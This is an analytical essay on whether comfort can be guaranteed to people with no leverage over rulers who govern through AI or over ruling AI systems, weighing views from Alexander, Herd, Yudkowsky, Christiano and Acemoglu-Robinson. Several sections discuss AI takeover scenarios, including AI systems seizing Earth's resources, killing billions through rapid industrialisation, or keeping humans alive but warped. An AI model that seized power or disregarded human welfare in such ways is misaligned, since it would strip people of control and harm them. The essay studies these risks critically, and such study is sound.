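# Can comfort for all be guaranteed to people with no leverage over their AI rulers?

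## What a guarantee of comfort would have to be

Researchers who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence (AI) have described a possible future in which machines do nearly all productive work, a handful of rulers hold power permanently, and everyone else lives in material comfort with no say in how the rulers govern. This future is milder than the tyranny or destitution that most writers on concentrated power worry about. Food, housing, medicine and entertainment are plentiful, but people have no means to insist on them. It is an open question whether anything could make that comfort secure, or whether it would last only as long as the rulers' goodwill.

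*Extreme power concentration*, an overview from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, includes a fictional scenario. In 2029 an American company, Apex AI, builds a system that does AI research as well as human scientists can. The US government, afraid of falling behind China, pulls all national AI development into a classified council of officials and executives, and Apex takes three of its nine seats. By 2032 AI companies supply most federal tax revenue, unemployment is rising, and the council makes the main decisions about redistributing income. By 2035 the US economy has tripled and, without a coup, a few executives steer every major decision through AI systems that draft and evaluate proposals and filter the news. The council in this scenario could still pay every citizen a handsome income, and the overview accepts that under concentrated power most people could live far better than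 today's very richest, "if the powerful chose to allow it".

Such a future is far from certain. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047, but a 50% chance that all occupations would be automated only by 2116. Progress might also stall, or voters and the press might push back in time. Guaranteeing comfort becomes an acute problem if nothing stops or slows this change, so any guarantee should be judged by the worst case, in which people have nothing they can withhold.

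### What people can withhold now

Leverage here means the power to make a ruler worse off by withholding labour, votes, taxes, obedience or peace. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve human interests tolerably well largely because they cannot function without human participation, and that they will serve those interests less well as AI replaces it.

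Work is the most familiar form of leverage. Labour receives about 60% of American GDP, a share that has hardly changed in a century, and strikes hurt because they stop production. Once AI systems can do the same jobs for less, strikes no longer stop production. Workers who lose their wages also lose their influence as consumers, whose spending makes up around 70% of American GDP.

A government funded by taxes on its citizens' earnings has a selfish reason to keep them healthy, schooled and employed. That reason weakens if AI companies pay most of the tax. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of a "token tax" on AI, compares the result to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income instead of their citizens' labour. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is doubtful for the two Gulf states, and the error matters because a ruler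 who doesn't need people's taxes has lost one reason to pay for their comfort but may still do so.

Elections could survive all this in form. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws, and even interpret existing ones, so that votes count for less. 80,000 Hours adds that change could be so fast that elections come too rarely to have much influence. Elections also remove a ruler only if officials, judges and soldiers act on the result, so a ruler whose officials and soldiers are obedient machines can lose an election and stay in office.

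Military service gave ordinary people leverage because states that needed large, motivated armies had reason to extend political rights and pay for schools. Kulveit and colleagues note that even a totalitarian regime needs people to staff its police, and any of them may refuse an order or stand aside while others rebel. With autonomous weapons and automated surveillance, a ruler would no longer depend on soldiers and police.

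The last resort is revolt. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* recounts that democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands followed the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany. The timing fits the idea that frightened rulers make concessions, but doesn't prove it. A state with capable AI might predict and suppress unrest before it could frighten its rulers.

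These losses compound. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if the state replaced lost wages with an income for everyone, citizens would depend on the government for money while the government would no longer depend on their earnings. Economic leverage would then pass to the government.

### People who rule through AI, and AI systems that rule

The phrase "AI rulers" covers two situations. A few people may rule through AI systems that obey them, as the Apex executives do, or AI systems may themselves rule, with no human in charge.

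In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes several kinds of disempowerment that people could suffer under AI rule. Domination means that someone holds illegitimate power over them. Incapacitation means that they can no longer build good lives for themselves because they lack, for example, food, shelter or social ties. Disenfranchisement means that humanity has lost its influence over where civilisation goes. A comfortable population without leverage is disenfranchised but suffers little incapacitation, at least for a while. Bales gives an extreme case in which AI systems build a civilisation across the galaxy and leave humanity most of the Earth's resources.

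AI systems might leave people the Earth out of self-interest rather than kindness. If humans had sufficiently destructive weapons, and could still use them after an attack, the AI systems might lose more than they gained by seizing the planet. This is ordinary leverage, and it might not last. Bales describes a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, in which AI systems are strong enough to control people but still have something to gain from human labour or to fear from human anger. Beyond that zone, they have less reason to control people and one fewer incentive not to harm them.

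Human and AI rulers would also differ in the source of any goodwill. Human rulers may have consciences, have friends among the people they rule and want to be admired, and they also grow old and hand on power. An AI system's concern for people would have to come from its training. Bales assumes for the sake of argument that the system has no such concern, but allows that developers might control its goals well enough to secure a minimal respect for humans.

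### The provision condition

A simple inequality, which can be called the provision condition, puts these considerations in one place. A ruler provides comfort if

c ≤ qL + v

where c is the cost of keeping people comfortable, q is the chance that they would retaliate effectively if they lost that comfort, L is the loss that retaliation would cause the ruler, and v is the value that the ruler puts on their comfort for any other reason. That last term takes in compassion, religious duty, pride, habit and the wish for approval. All the amounts are in the same unit, namely what the ruler would give up. The condition is a rough tool. It treats the ruler as a single calculating person and comfort as all or nothing, whereas real rulers bargain with one another and can provide half-measures.

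Suppose a ruler controls resources worth 1,000 a year and comfort for everyone costs 20. A successful wave of strikes and sabotage would cost the ruler 400, and people have a one in ten chance of carrying one out. The ruler also cares about people a little, and values their comfort at v = 5. The right-hand side is then 0.1 × 400 + 5 = 45, well above 20, so the ruler pays. Affection barely affects this result. The ruler would still pay if v were zero, and would break even if it disliked the population enough to put v at −20.

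If q is zero, L no longer matters and the condition becomes c ≤ v, where people without leverage control neither c nor v. With the same numbers, the condition is 20 ≤ 5, which is false, so provision stops. If AI cut the cost of comfort from 20 to 4, the ruler would pay again, but the small drop in affection from 5 to 3, which made no difference in the earlier case, would now end the payments.

AI can push the product qL towards zero by shrinking either q or L. In a strike, the stoppage may be quite certain, but the ruler's loss, L, falls towards zero once machines do the work. A successful revolt would still cause the ruler an enormous loss, but its chance of success, q, falls towards zero once machines do the policing.

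Even with abundance, c stays above zero, because comfort takes land, energy and materials that the ruler could have used for something else. An AI system with what Bales calls broadly-scoped goals, which extend over long periods and large scales, might have a use for all of them. The value of v can also be negative. 80,000 Hours mentions spite and fanatical ideology as motives that could remain after any rational need for repression had ended, and a spiteful ruler might refuse people comfort even if c were zero.

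### Affordable, likely and guaranteed

Discussions of AI and abundance tend to run together three claims that the provision condition keeps apart.

Calling comfort affordable means only that c is small next to what the rulers command, which could be true even if they provided nothing. In the example above, comfort takes 2% of the ruler's resources. If those resources grew a hundredfold and comfort still required the same amount, it would take 0.02%.

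Someone who calls comfort likely is forecasting that the condition will hold. If people have no leverage, this means that v will stay at or above c. The forecast may be a good one, but it depends on who the rulers are, how they came to power and what happens to their wishes afterwards.

Comfort is guaranteed only under an arrangement that would continue it even if the ruler stopped wanting to provide it, that is, even if v fell to zero or below. The arrangement need not protect people from disasters such as asteroid impacts. A forecast about v is not a guarantee, however confident it is. The difference grows with time, so it matters a great deal if the rulers are permanent. Suppose there is a constant 1% chance each year that the rulers end the provision. Comfort is then 99% likely to last through next year, but only about 37% likely to last a century and less than 1% likely to last five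 centuries.

Even careful work can easily confuse making comfort more likely with guaranteeing it. *Position* recommends that legislatures pass a token tax before governments lose all incentive to look after citizens. Passing the tax early may well make comfort more likely, but it would guarantee comfort only if something stopped a later government from repealing it. A government that had lost the incentive to look after citizens would also have lost its reason to keep the tax.

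### Why a promise is not enough

Rulers could promise to provide, and might mean it, but people do not believe a promise when the promiser will later have both the power and a reason to break it. This is called the commitment problem. David Hume gives an example in the section *Of the obligation of promises* in his *Treatise of Human Nature*. Two neighbours grow corn. One field ripens today and the other tomorrow, and each farmer needs the other's help to bring in the crop. The farmer with the later field could help today in return for a promise of help tomorrow, but by then the neighbour's corn will be in, and the neighbour will have nothing more to gain. Expecting this, the farmer does not help, and both lose harvests that a reliable promise would have saved.

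People who still have some leverage over AI companies and governments are like the farmer who has to help first. They can offer work, votes and consent now in exchange for a promise of comfort later, when the other side will need none of these. Even a sincere promise does not fix what the ruler, or the ruler's successor, will want in thirty years.

Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) models this problem with a condition similar in form to the provision condition. The elite cares only about its own income, so v is zero, and q is the chance that the poor can revolt in a given period. The elite cannot commit to future transfers unless it will also face a threat in the future. On their account, nineteenth-century elites therefore gave away the vote itself, which put taxation in the hands of people who wanted redistribution. *Democratization as a Continuous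 Choice* (2020) comments on a correction that Acemoglu and Robinson made to the first proposition of the 2000 paper, so their reasoning about commitment is safer to borrow than their exact thresholds. That reasoning also assumes that nobody can take the vote back once the elite has granted it. They argue that excluding people again is hard once political parties exist, but it would be much easier for a ruler with automated police and an automated economy.

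### How a guarantee can fail

A supposed guarantee of comfort can fail in five ways. The simplest is that the comfort never arrives. Rulers make promises during the transition, people lose their leverage before the rulers have to keep those promises, and v turns out to be smaller than c.

Rulers may also provide comfort for a time and then withdraw it. Acemoglu and Robinson observe that redistribution alone is easy to reverse when the threat of revolution subsides. 80,000 Hours expects rulers who begin with good intentions to backtrack too, because they would be strongly tempted to do so whenever other people's interests became inconvenient and would suffer no repercussions.

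Decay is harder to see because nobody has to decide on it. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which AI systems compete with people for land, energy and raw materials. Prices of necessities climb, and supply chains that serve only humans fall out of use. A fixed income could keep arriving every month while buying less and less.

What is provided may also not be what people need. In present societies, producers and officials learn from purchases, complaints and votes that something has gone wrong, but people without leverage may find that nobody has to listen. The same paper suggests that cheap machine cognition could make entertainment abundant, including virtual worlds full of AI characters, while resource-heavy goods such as housing are out of reach.

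Finally, rulers could replace welfare with induced contentment. Kulveit and colleagues mention drugs that make it easy to stay in pleasurable mental states. If a ruler values the sight of a happy population, changing people may take fewer resources than meeting their needs. The provision condition would then hold easily, with v satisfied at a very low c, and people might report that all was well.

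Decay, mismatch and induced contentment can all occur while a ruler technically keeps a promise. A guarantee therefore has to state what it covers and who decides whether people have received it, and it has to prevent the ruler from changing or withdrawing the provision later.

### Where opinions divide

Writers take four main views on whether such a guarantee is possible. The most optimistic is that rulers will provide comfort for everyone because it will cost them almost nothing, so even slight benevolence is enough. A second view is that provision will end when rulers no longer need people, because qL was the reason for it all along and v tends to fall with qL. Some writers look for a technical solution, in which AI systems carry out a welfare promise and refuse any later order to abandon it. Others object to the whole arrangement on the ground of non-domination, which means not being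 subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not that power is used. They argue that comfort is never guaranteed if someone else can take it away at will, however long it lasts.

The disagreement is largely empirical. Political economy can show whether what people receive depends on what they can withhold, and history can show whether promises were kept to people who could not enforce them. Both are evidence of how much qL has mattered in the past. How far anyone can rely on v depends on whether rulers' intentions last over time and through succession, and whether the wish for legitimacy and esteem still constrains a ruler who fears nobody. Even a well-meaning ruler might fail if people's inability to complain kept the ruler from learning what they need, or if the ruler produced contentment in place of welfare.

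## The view that rulers will provide because it costs them almost nothing

People who hold the most hopeful of the four views can accept that qL, the expected loss from retaliation, may fall to zero. They expect c, the cost of comfort, to fall so low that even a ruler's slight goodwill would outweigh it.

### The arithmetic of abundance

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander put forward a well-known version of this view at the turn of 2026 in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He wrote it for well-off people in Silicon Valley who feared that anyone not rich before AI took over all work would sink into a "permanent underclass". He described rule by a few oligarchs as a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and abundance for all, and assured readers that even there "you'll be fine". Since Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give 10%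 of his wealth to the less fortunate, Alexander joked that the worst case would be owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

He set out the reasoning more soberly in *Open Thread 415*. If total wealth grew 100-fold, which he compares to the Industrial Revolution, 1% of it would equal all of today's wealth, so redistributing that 1% would be enough to keep everyone as well off as they are now. If wealth grew a million-fold, as it might if people settled the solar system, 0.0001% would be enough. Alexander compares these shares with what Americans redistribute today, about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government, and expects some mixture of the two to reach the target.

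The comparison is loose. Alexander's target is a share of wealth, while the American figures are shares of income. Much charitable money goes to churches, universities and hospitals, and most of it stays in the country, whereas a guarantee of comfort would have to reach everyone. Of Alexander's two figures, only the 2% resembles what rulers might give to people who could not press them, because the government that collects and spends the 25% has to win elections. Norway's government does too, even though oil pays for much of its generous state.

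The growth also has to arrive in time. Suppose that a ruler is willing to spend 0.01% of its resources on other people, who have no other income. After million-fold growth, that would come to 100 times all the wealth that exists today. After 100-fold growth, it would come to a hundredth of today's wealth, and most people would be destitute. Alexander sees a related danger for workers in the industries that AI transforms first, who may have a very bad time before the economy has grown much. He allows that there might be very many of them and that their savings might run out before their troubles end.

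He therefore recommends having some savings, since $25,000 in the stock market now would become $2.5 million after 100-fold growth. But shares are a legal claim, and a ruler whom nobody can pressure can choose whether to honour it. Although Alexander considers coups by AI executives and rule by a tiny number of people serious dangers, he thinks they threaten democracy and freedom more than they threaten his readers with poverty. He may be right, but the arithmetic shows only how large a gift would be needed. Whether a ruler would make it depends on the ruler's motives.

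### Why secure rulers might be kind

Seth Herd, who writes on how to make advanced AI safe, gave a fuller account of those motives in 2026. He considers one person, or a small cooperative group, in control of a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. The system obeys its owner and has no rivals. Herd thinks most people wish others more good than ill. He thinks powerful people are modestly worse than average, but that they usually care for children and pets, attempt some charity, and try to outdo rivals rather than torment subjects. Even mild goodwill would do people a lot of good if a ruler could make everyone wealthier than a king with a single instruction.

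The obvious objection is that history is full of cruel rulers. Herd answers that rulers were mostly cruel for gain, or else out of fear or ignorance. Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congolese for the rubber trade, and Americans destroyed Native American societies to get their land. Russian nobles could have treated their serfs better and lost only a little comfort, but they would have lost something, and some of the worst abuses seem to have come from nobles who faced ruin. Many monarchs also knew that losing power could mean death or torture for themselves and their families.

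Herd thinks ignorance did even more harm. A regional party chief promised the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, and had so many animals slaughtered that he crippled production for years. Herd believes that under dictators, famines caused by bad management killed at least ten times as many people as malice did, though he notes that the ratio depends on how one counts deaths that a ruler foresaw and accepted. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would need nobody's labour, would not fear being overthrown, and would have an adviser with no reason to lie.

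Herd also expects such a ruler to improve, saying that secure power "purifies". Over decades or centuries, critics would call the ruler a tyrant and a child, the ruler would ask the AI whether they had a point, and the AI would answer honestly unless ordered to soften its replies. Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99%, meaning one that the people living in it would approve of and that thoughtful people today would mostly approve of. He puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 1–10%, mainly because a sadist or a person without empathy might gain control.

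These numbers are informed guesses, as Herd acknowledges. He says that almost nobody has analysed the question closely, that the support from psychology is indirect, and that the matter is too uncertain to bet the future on. He accepts that malevolent people are overrepresented in high positions. He would rather slow or pause AI development than concentrate power, and he defends concentration mainly as less dangerous than giving everyone an AI that can build new weapons. His historical evidence is also too thin for his argument. He says he knows Russian serfdom only from asking AI models about it. More importantly, examples of rulers who were cruel for gain do not show how rulers behave when cruelty gains them nothing. If past rulers were too insecure for their conduct to count against Herd's thesis, it cannot count in its favour either.

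### Other motives and other rulers

Herd published his argument as one side of a debate with the pseudonymous writer cousin_it. Over about a month, they exchanged some ten rounds of drafts, each strengthening his own statement in response to the other's. cousin_it replies that powerful people feel at least a slight urge to lord it over others as well as to be charitable, and that absolute power makes the first as easy to indulge as the second.

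In the provision condition, this is a dispute about whether v is above zero. If v is the ruler's goodwill minus the ruler's wish to dominate, a tiny c helps only when v is positive. Herd accepts this framing. He says a ruler's care for people's wellbeing need only slightly exceed any wish for them to suffer, and he thinks nearly everyone meets that standard. cousin_it cites the easily preventable homelessness in today's rich societies as a sign of how little goodwill there is. Herd replies that in a world of vast abundance even the scraps would be huge. Homelessness is evidence against strong, general generosity, but it is weaker evidence against the very slight generosity that Herd's argument needs.

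King Leopold II treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly in the same years. cousin_it attributes the difference to how much power he had over each group, while Herd attributes it to the profit from Congolese rubber. The case can't show which explanation is right, because the Congolese were both more helpless than the Belgians and more profitable to abuse. cousin_it considers the Native Americans a closer parallel for a population whose labour nobody wants. But they were in the way of people who wanted their land, and a ruler with the resources of several planets might not want anyone's land so badly.

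cousin_it also doubts the honest adviser. Rulers have always liked yes-men, and he expects them to refuse an AI that second-guesses them. He cites the American government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict it in any way. Herd replies that a person bold enough to seize control is unlikely to choose self-deception on purpose, but he concedes that leaders gather flatterers and may tell their AI to flatter them as well. Without the honest adviser, Herd's account of why rulers would improve loses much of its force. A ruler could still be generous, but might give people what an ideology or a religion said they needed. cousin_it's examples are conversion therapy for gay people and an attempt to remake everyone as a model citizen.

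The debate so far concerns a single ruler. If there were several, cousin_it expects that some people would live in pleasant zones run by charitable rulers and many others in zones run by someone less nice. Suppose that ten rulers divide the world, that their characters are independent of one another, and that each has a 5% chance of turning out very bad, a figure from the middle of Herd's range. The average person would then have a 95% chance of avoiding a very bad ruler, but the chance that everyone does would be only about 60% (0.95¹⁰). At the low and high ends of Herd's range, the chance that everyone does would be about 90% and 35%.

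Several rulers might also compete, and cousin_it argues that those who care least about ordinary people would win because they spend nothing on them. How much this matters depends on how rich the rulers already are. If two rulers earn the same returns on their investments, but one gives away 1% of everything it owns each year, after a century it has about 37% as much as its rival, which could be fatal in a war. But if comfort has a fixed cost and both rulers keep getting richer, the yearly share soon drops far below 1%, and the generous ruler falls hardly any further behind. The danger is therefore greatest early on, when resources are scarce. Herd expects intense competition to be fairly brief, and the risk of it is one reason he prefers a single ruler.

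### What a small share would buy

Alexander's target of 1/G would keep living standards at today's level. After million-fold growth, a population with exactly that share would own a millionth of what existed. Alexander thinks that differences in wealth might "grate" even if everyone were richer than today, and he treats this mostly as a matter of pride.

Some critics think the gap would matter more than that. If people can live for as long as they have energy and materials, those with a small share of the universe would have shorter lives as well as smaller houses. The poor in today's rich countries seldom starve, and they live better in many ways than the poor of past centuries, yet some still die because they can't afford treatment. The future poor might likewise be richer than anyone alive today and still die for lack of something their rulers take for granted. Suppose a treatment for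 old age cost, per person, a thousand times what an average person owns today. Providing it to everyone after million-fold growth would take 0.1% of all wealth. That is still a small share, but it is a thousand times Alexander's figure, so anyone who predicts that rulers will pay c has to say whether c includes the treatment.

Growth may also shrink c less than Alexander's arithmetic suggests, because c measures how much the ruler minds what it gives up. Most people value each extra million less than the last. A ruler like that would barely mind giving up a millionth of a vast fortune, and the argument works. But a ruler might have a purpose for which every further star is as useful as the one before, such as building the largest possible monument or filling space with copies of something. Such a ruler loses as much by giving up one star when it owns a billion as when it owns two, even though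 the star is a smaller fraction of its wealth, so v has to be correspondingly larger.

### Whether ruling AIs would be slightly kind

People have better reason to worry about a ruler of that sort if it is an AI system. In 2024 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field that studies the dangers of superintelligence, argued against the belief that superintelligent machines would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the $170 billion that Yudkowsky attributes to the French businessman Bernard Arnault is about $77, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 unless he wants to, however rich he is. Yudkowsky adds that trade would not help, because people would have to offer the machines something the machines valued more than the sunlight and could not make themselves with fewer resources.

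In Yudkowsky's Arnault example, c is tiny but v is zero, so the provision condition fails and nothing is provided. The example doesn't show that v would be zero for a ruling AI. Arnault has given large sums to charity, about $100 million by one rough estimate, so it would have been correct to predict that he would give something away, but wrong to predict that he would give it to any particular person. To be provided for, people under a ruling AI would need to be among the things it happened to care about.

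The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks it quite plausible that AI rulers would provide for people. He defines kindness as the share of its resources that an agent would use to help weaker agents get what they want. Humans, he argues, collectively use well over a millionth of their resources this way, even for animals. For an AI that controlled the resources of many stars, a trillionth might be enough to let people live well. Humans are the only intelligent species observed so far, and they turned out at least slightly kind without anyone trying to make them so. Christiano finds it strange to be confident that AI systems will be a million times less kind. Developers train AI systems to imitate people and to behave kindly towards them, and a system with many jumbled preferences is more likely to have a little kindness among them than a system with a single goal.

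Keeping people alive would take very little of a ruling AI's resources. According to Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the main sacrifice would be delay, because sparing people's habitat would slow the AI's industrial expansion, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. The notes estimate that this would use up well under a billionth of the resources AI systems could eventually reach. Even an extremely weak wish to keep people alive might therefore prevent many deaths from industrial expansion, but Redwood Research doubts that it would prevent many deaths from other causes in a takeover. Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people, through rapid industrialisation and conflict, at about 50%.

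Yudkowsky traces human kindness to accidents of evolution, such as the need to trade favours in small groups and the habit of understanding others through empathy. He thinks AI training is very unlikely to reproduce them. Christiano answers that having so many causes makes kindness look less like a fluke, because other minds would have their own lists of causes. But he accepts Yudkowsky's point that evolution stopped shaping humans before they were clever enough to reason their way out of kindness, whereas developers keep training AI systems as they become more intelligent. He agrees that this training would eventually remove kindness if it included enough cases where kindness was a serious handicap.

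Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's longtime colleague, doubts that a little kindness from an AI would take a form people could live with. An AI might grant people's wishes literally and give them power before they had the wisdom to use it, so that only the most careful survived. It might have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences includes letting the baby grow up. Soares suspects that even humans would rather improve a young alien species than simply fulfil its desires. He also points out that an agent may not spend even a trillionth of its resources on people if it likes a similar option slightly better. An AI with a faint fondness for people might prefer to make new, more agreeable ones, as cousin_it fears a human overlord would.

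Christiano thinks this makes ordinary decency sound harder than it is. People who want to help someone usually ask what that person wants, and if the person hates the proposed help, they try something else. They don't need a complete theory of another creature's interests to notice that it would rather not die. Soares eventually conceded at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that an AI with unplanned goals would keep people around and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them. This is a modest gain for anyone hoping for comfort, since a supposed guarantee can fail by leaving people alive but warped.

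Neither side has much evidence about minds that do not yet exist. Yudkowsky is right that rulers won't provide for people merely because doing so would take few of their resources. Christiano is right that so little goodwill is needed that it is hard to justify being nearly certain AI rulers would lack it. The case that human rulers would provide is stronger, because most humans care a little about strangers, and a ruler who wants admiration has another reason to be generous.

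### The price of a guarantee

If Herd and Alexander are right, comfort will be affordable after enormous growth, and most human rulers would probably provide it. A sympathetic ruler with plenty to spare easily meets the condition c ≤ v, and when the cost is very low, the condition can still hold after some of the ruler's affection fades. But a low cost doesn't protect people from a ruler who turns hostile or a successor who never cared about them.

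Such protection would require rulers to bind themselves, and Herd doesn't expect them to. He says someone with secure power is unlikely to commit to a fixed path because it would mean giving up freedom. He thinks this freedom is good, since a ruler who begins with foolish ideas can learn better ones. But it also lets a ruler stop providing. Growth makes food, housing and medicine cheaper, but rulers who bind themselves would still give up just as much freedom. They might therefore be reluctant to make a promise they can't break, even when keeping people comfortable costs them almost nothing.

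## The view that provision ends when rulers no longer need people

Alexander and Herd ask how much goodwill rulers would need once comfort cost them almost nothing. Other writers argue that governments and employers have provided for people mostly because they needed them, and that AI will end that need. Most of these writers have human rulers in mind, namely the owners of AI companies and the officials who control AI systems.

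### Comfort as a by-product of need

*The benevolence of the butcher*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, takes its title from Adam Smith's remark that people owe their dinner to the butcher's self-interest, not his kindness. The post explains industrial prosperity the same way. Machines let one worker produce hundreds or thousands of times more but produced nothing without workers, so owners still needed workers. They also needed those workers to be able to read, and they needed customers who could pay. Living standards rose, after much strife, because owners could not get very rich without making other people better off.

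An AI system that can do everything a worker does replaces workers instead of making them more productive. In the post's scenario, 10,000 people own all such systems and the accompanying robots. They could trade what their machines made with one another and leave everyone else to fend for themselves, and their economy would still work well. In the post's view, neither strikes nor revolts could change that.

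Other writers compare AI with oil and call the problem the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. On this account, a state funded by oil gains little money from good schools, and one funded by AI would gain even less. Oil states still need some workers, and they have a reason to develop their people's skills before the oil runs out or the world stops buying it, whereas AI systems keep improving and do not run out.

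This affects c, the net cost in the provision condition, because part of what a state spends on its people today is an investment. Suppose comfort costs 20 a year and keeps workers healthy and educated enough to pay 30 a year more in tax. Then c is −10, and even a ruler who feared nobody and cared about nobody would provide comfort. If AI makes the work worthless, the 30 disappears and c rises to 20. Abundance may lower c again, as Alexander expects, but it can't make c negative.

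The journalist Chris Dorrell reports in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* (2025) that taxes on employment made up just over 67% of American government revenue in 2024 and 46% of British revenue. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task a human can, would put this revenue at risk. Governments could tax capital instead, but Dorrell warns that they might then start to answer to a narrower group of corporate interests.

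Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) extended the argument from budgets to democracy. He thinks democracy ultimately depends on the population as a whole being needed to run the economy, and that its implicit social contract may stop working if that changes. He fears that a few people could become rich enough to control government policy. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American GDP, which would be $600 billion today. By Amodei's figures, Elon Musk already had about $700 billion, before most of AI's economic effects had occurred.

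### Ill will, indifference and competition

These writers agree that rulers will stop needing people, but they disagree about why rulers would stop providing for them. Few of them assume that rulers would be malicious. The overlord that cousin_it fears enjoys dominating people, whereas the 10,000 owners in the LessWrong post have no use for them. According to the post, some companies would share their gains anyway, just as some now pay workers more than they have to, but these companies would be exceptions. Indifference is a fairly mild obstacle to provision if, as Herd argues, a little goodwill is enough.

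In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho argues that once production, innovation and military strength no longer depend on a country's population, elites will have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education and no incentive to support a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. He also suggests that goodwill might disappear if elites cut their ties with everyone else and retreated into isolated palace households, which would break institutions that rest on empathy, national identity and mutual dependence.

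If Carvalho is right, v depends on qL, because rulers lose their fellow feeling for people they no longer need or meet. He imagines elites who see no reason for the masses to exist once machines can supply the same services with less energy. He calls all this a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. His closest precedent is the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism, a parallel cousin_it also draws.

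In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government could stop serving its people even if nobody decided that it should and every AI system did exactly what it was told. In their account, states adopt AI because rival states might do so first, because it makes administration cheaper, and because machines, unlike officials, do not take bribes or build up power of their own. The early results might look like good government, with less crime, less petty corruption and better services. But as citizens contribute less, a government loses less by ignoring them or cutting back their liberties.

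The competition cousin_it expects among rulers could also arise between countries, if one that taxed its AI industry heavily to support its people fell behind one that didn't. Dorrell cites a study of Britain by researchers at the International Monetary Fund, who found that a 15% tax on capital income would limit inequality but cost households more than twice as much income as it raised. The study models an economy much like today's, so the result may not hold if AI makes growth very fast. Still, it suggests that c can be larger than the sum people receive.

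*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) finds a similar problem among companies. It models several identical firms, each choosing how much of its workforce to replace with AI, in a market where workers are also customers. Suppose ten firms each pay 100 in wages, machines could do the work for 30, and each firm's dismissed workers would spend 80 less, spread evenly across the ten firms. A firm that automates alone saves 70 and loses 8 in sales. If all ten automate, each saves 70 and loses 80. Every firm would be better off if all held back, but each gains by automating no matter what the others do, so no voluntary agreement to hold back would enforce itself.

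The model concerns firms rather than rulers, but it weakens the hope that owners will look after people because they need customers. Even if owners need customers, they may be unable to support them unless a government makes all owners pay. If owners eventually trade mostly with one another, as in the LessWrong post, they will not need ordinary customers.

### Why elites gave away power

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, by Acemoglu and Robinson, formally models the idea that fear produces concessions. In the model, a rich elite and a poor majority live through an endless series of years. The elite begins with all the political power, including the power to set a tax whose proceeds everyone shares equally. The tax has a ceiling because, above it, people would move their wealth into production that the state can't tax.

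In most years a revolt would destroy so much that the poor would gain nothing. In some years, perhaps during a slump or after a lost war, revolt is worthwhile. Everyone can see which kind of year it is. The elite then either gives the poor the vote or keeps power and sets the tax, and the poor decide whether to revolt. A revolt always succeeds, so the elite loses everything and the poor share whatever survives. If the elite grants the vote, the poor majority sets the tax from then on.

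In a year with little threat of revolt, the elite pays the poor nothing. When the threat is high, it would like to prevent revolt with a transfer, but the poor know that the transfers will stop once the danger has passed. They compare revolt with everything they can expect over time from an elite that pays only when threatened. If the expected transfers are enough to prevent revolt, the elite keeps power. Otherwise it extends the vote to the poor, which it prefers to losing everything.

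Suppose that revolt is possible in one year out of five, that people value each year at 0.9 of the year before, and that the largest possible transfer is worth T a year. If revolt is possible this year, the elite pays T now. All later years together count for 9 times this year (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on), and the elite will pay in only a fifth of them, which adds 1.8T. Payment only in years when revolt is possible is therefore worth 2.8T to the people. A transfer every year would be worth T + 9T = 10T.

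If revolt is worth 5T, people will reject the 2.8T. They would accept 10T, but the elite can't credibly promise it, because it would save T by breaking the promise in the first safe year. The vote solves the problem by letting people set the tax themselves every year. The result depends on how often danger returns:

| Chance that a year is dangerous | Value of payments made only in dangerous years | What prevents a revolt worth 5T |
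|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5.5T | Payments in dangerous years |
| 1 in 5 | 2.8T | A lasting handover of power |
| 1 in 100 | 1.09T | A lasting handover of power, when a dangerous year comes |
| 0 | No payments | Nothing is needed |

People who can often revolt may settle for transfers, because an elite that will soon be frightened again will soon pay again. If they can seldom revolt, they have to win the right to vote while they have the chance. If the threat of revolt disappears altogether, the elite is just as selfish as before, but it keeps the peace without paying transfers or sharing power.

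AI might remove the threat of revolt abruptly. Suppose mass unemployment makes revolt possible in one final year, just before machines take over policing. A transfer in that year is worth only T, because no dangerous year will follow it, so the elite's offer falls furthest short of what revolt would bring. In the model, a rational elite would then hand over power. But an elite with a machine army might later be able to take the vote back. People would therefore have one last chance to demand something that could outlast the threat of revolt, and the vote alone might not be enough.

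Amodei relies on a similar threat when he urges billionaires to support a well-designed tax, warning that otherwise they will get a bad one designed by a mob. This gives them a good reason only while they have a mob to fear. He also says the wealthy have an obligation to help, and that Anthropic's co-founders have all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, far more than the 10% in Alexander's joke. This appeal could still work after the mob had lost its power, but only on people who felt the obligation.

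*Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theory of why capitalism survives its crises, builds on the same model. Its elite redistributes just enough to make revolt not worthwhile. It uses voting rights, constitutional social rights and automatic stabilisers (payments, such as unemployment benefit, that rise in a slump without a new law) to make its promises last beyond the moment of danger. As the threat of revolt shrinks, the elite would cut redistribution to match, unless those institutions stopped it.

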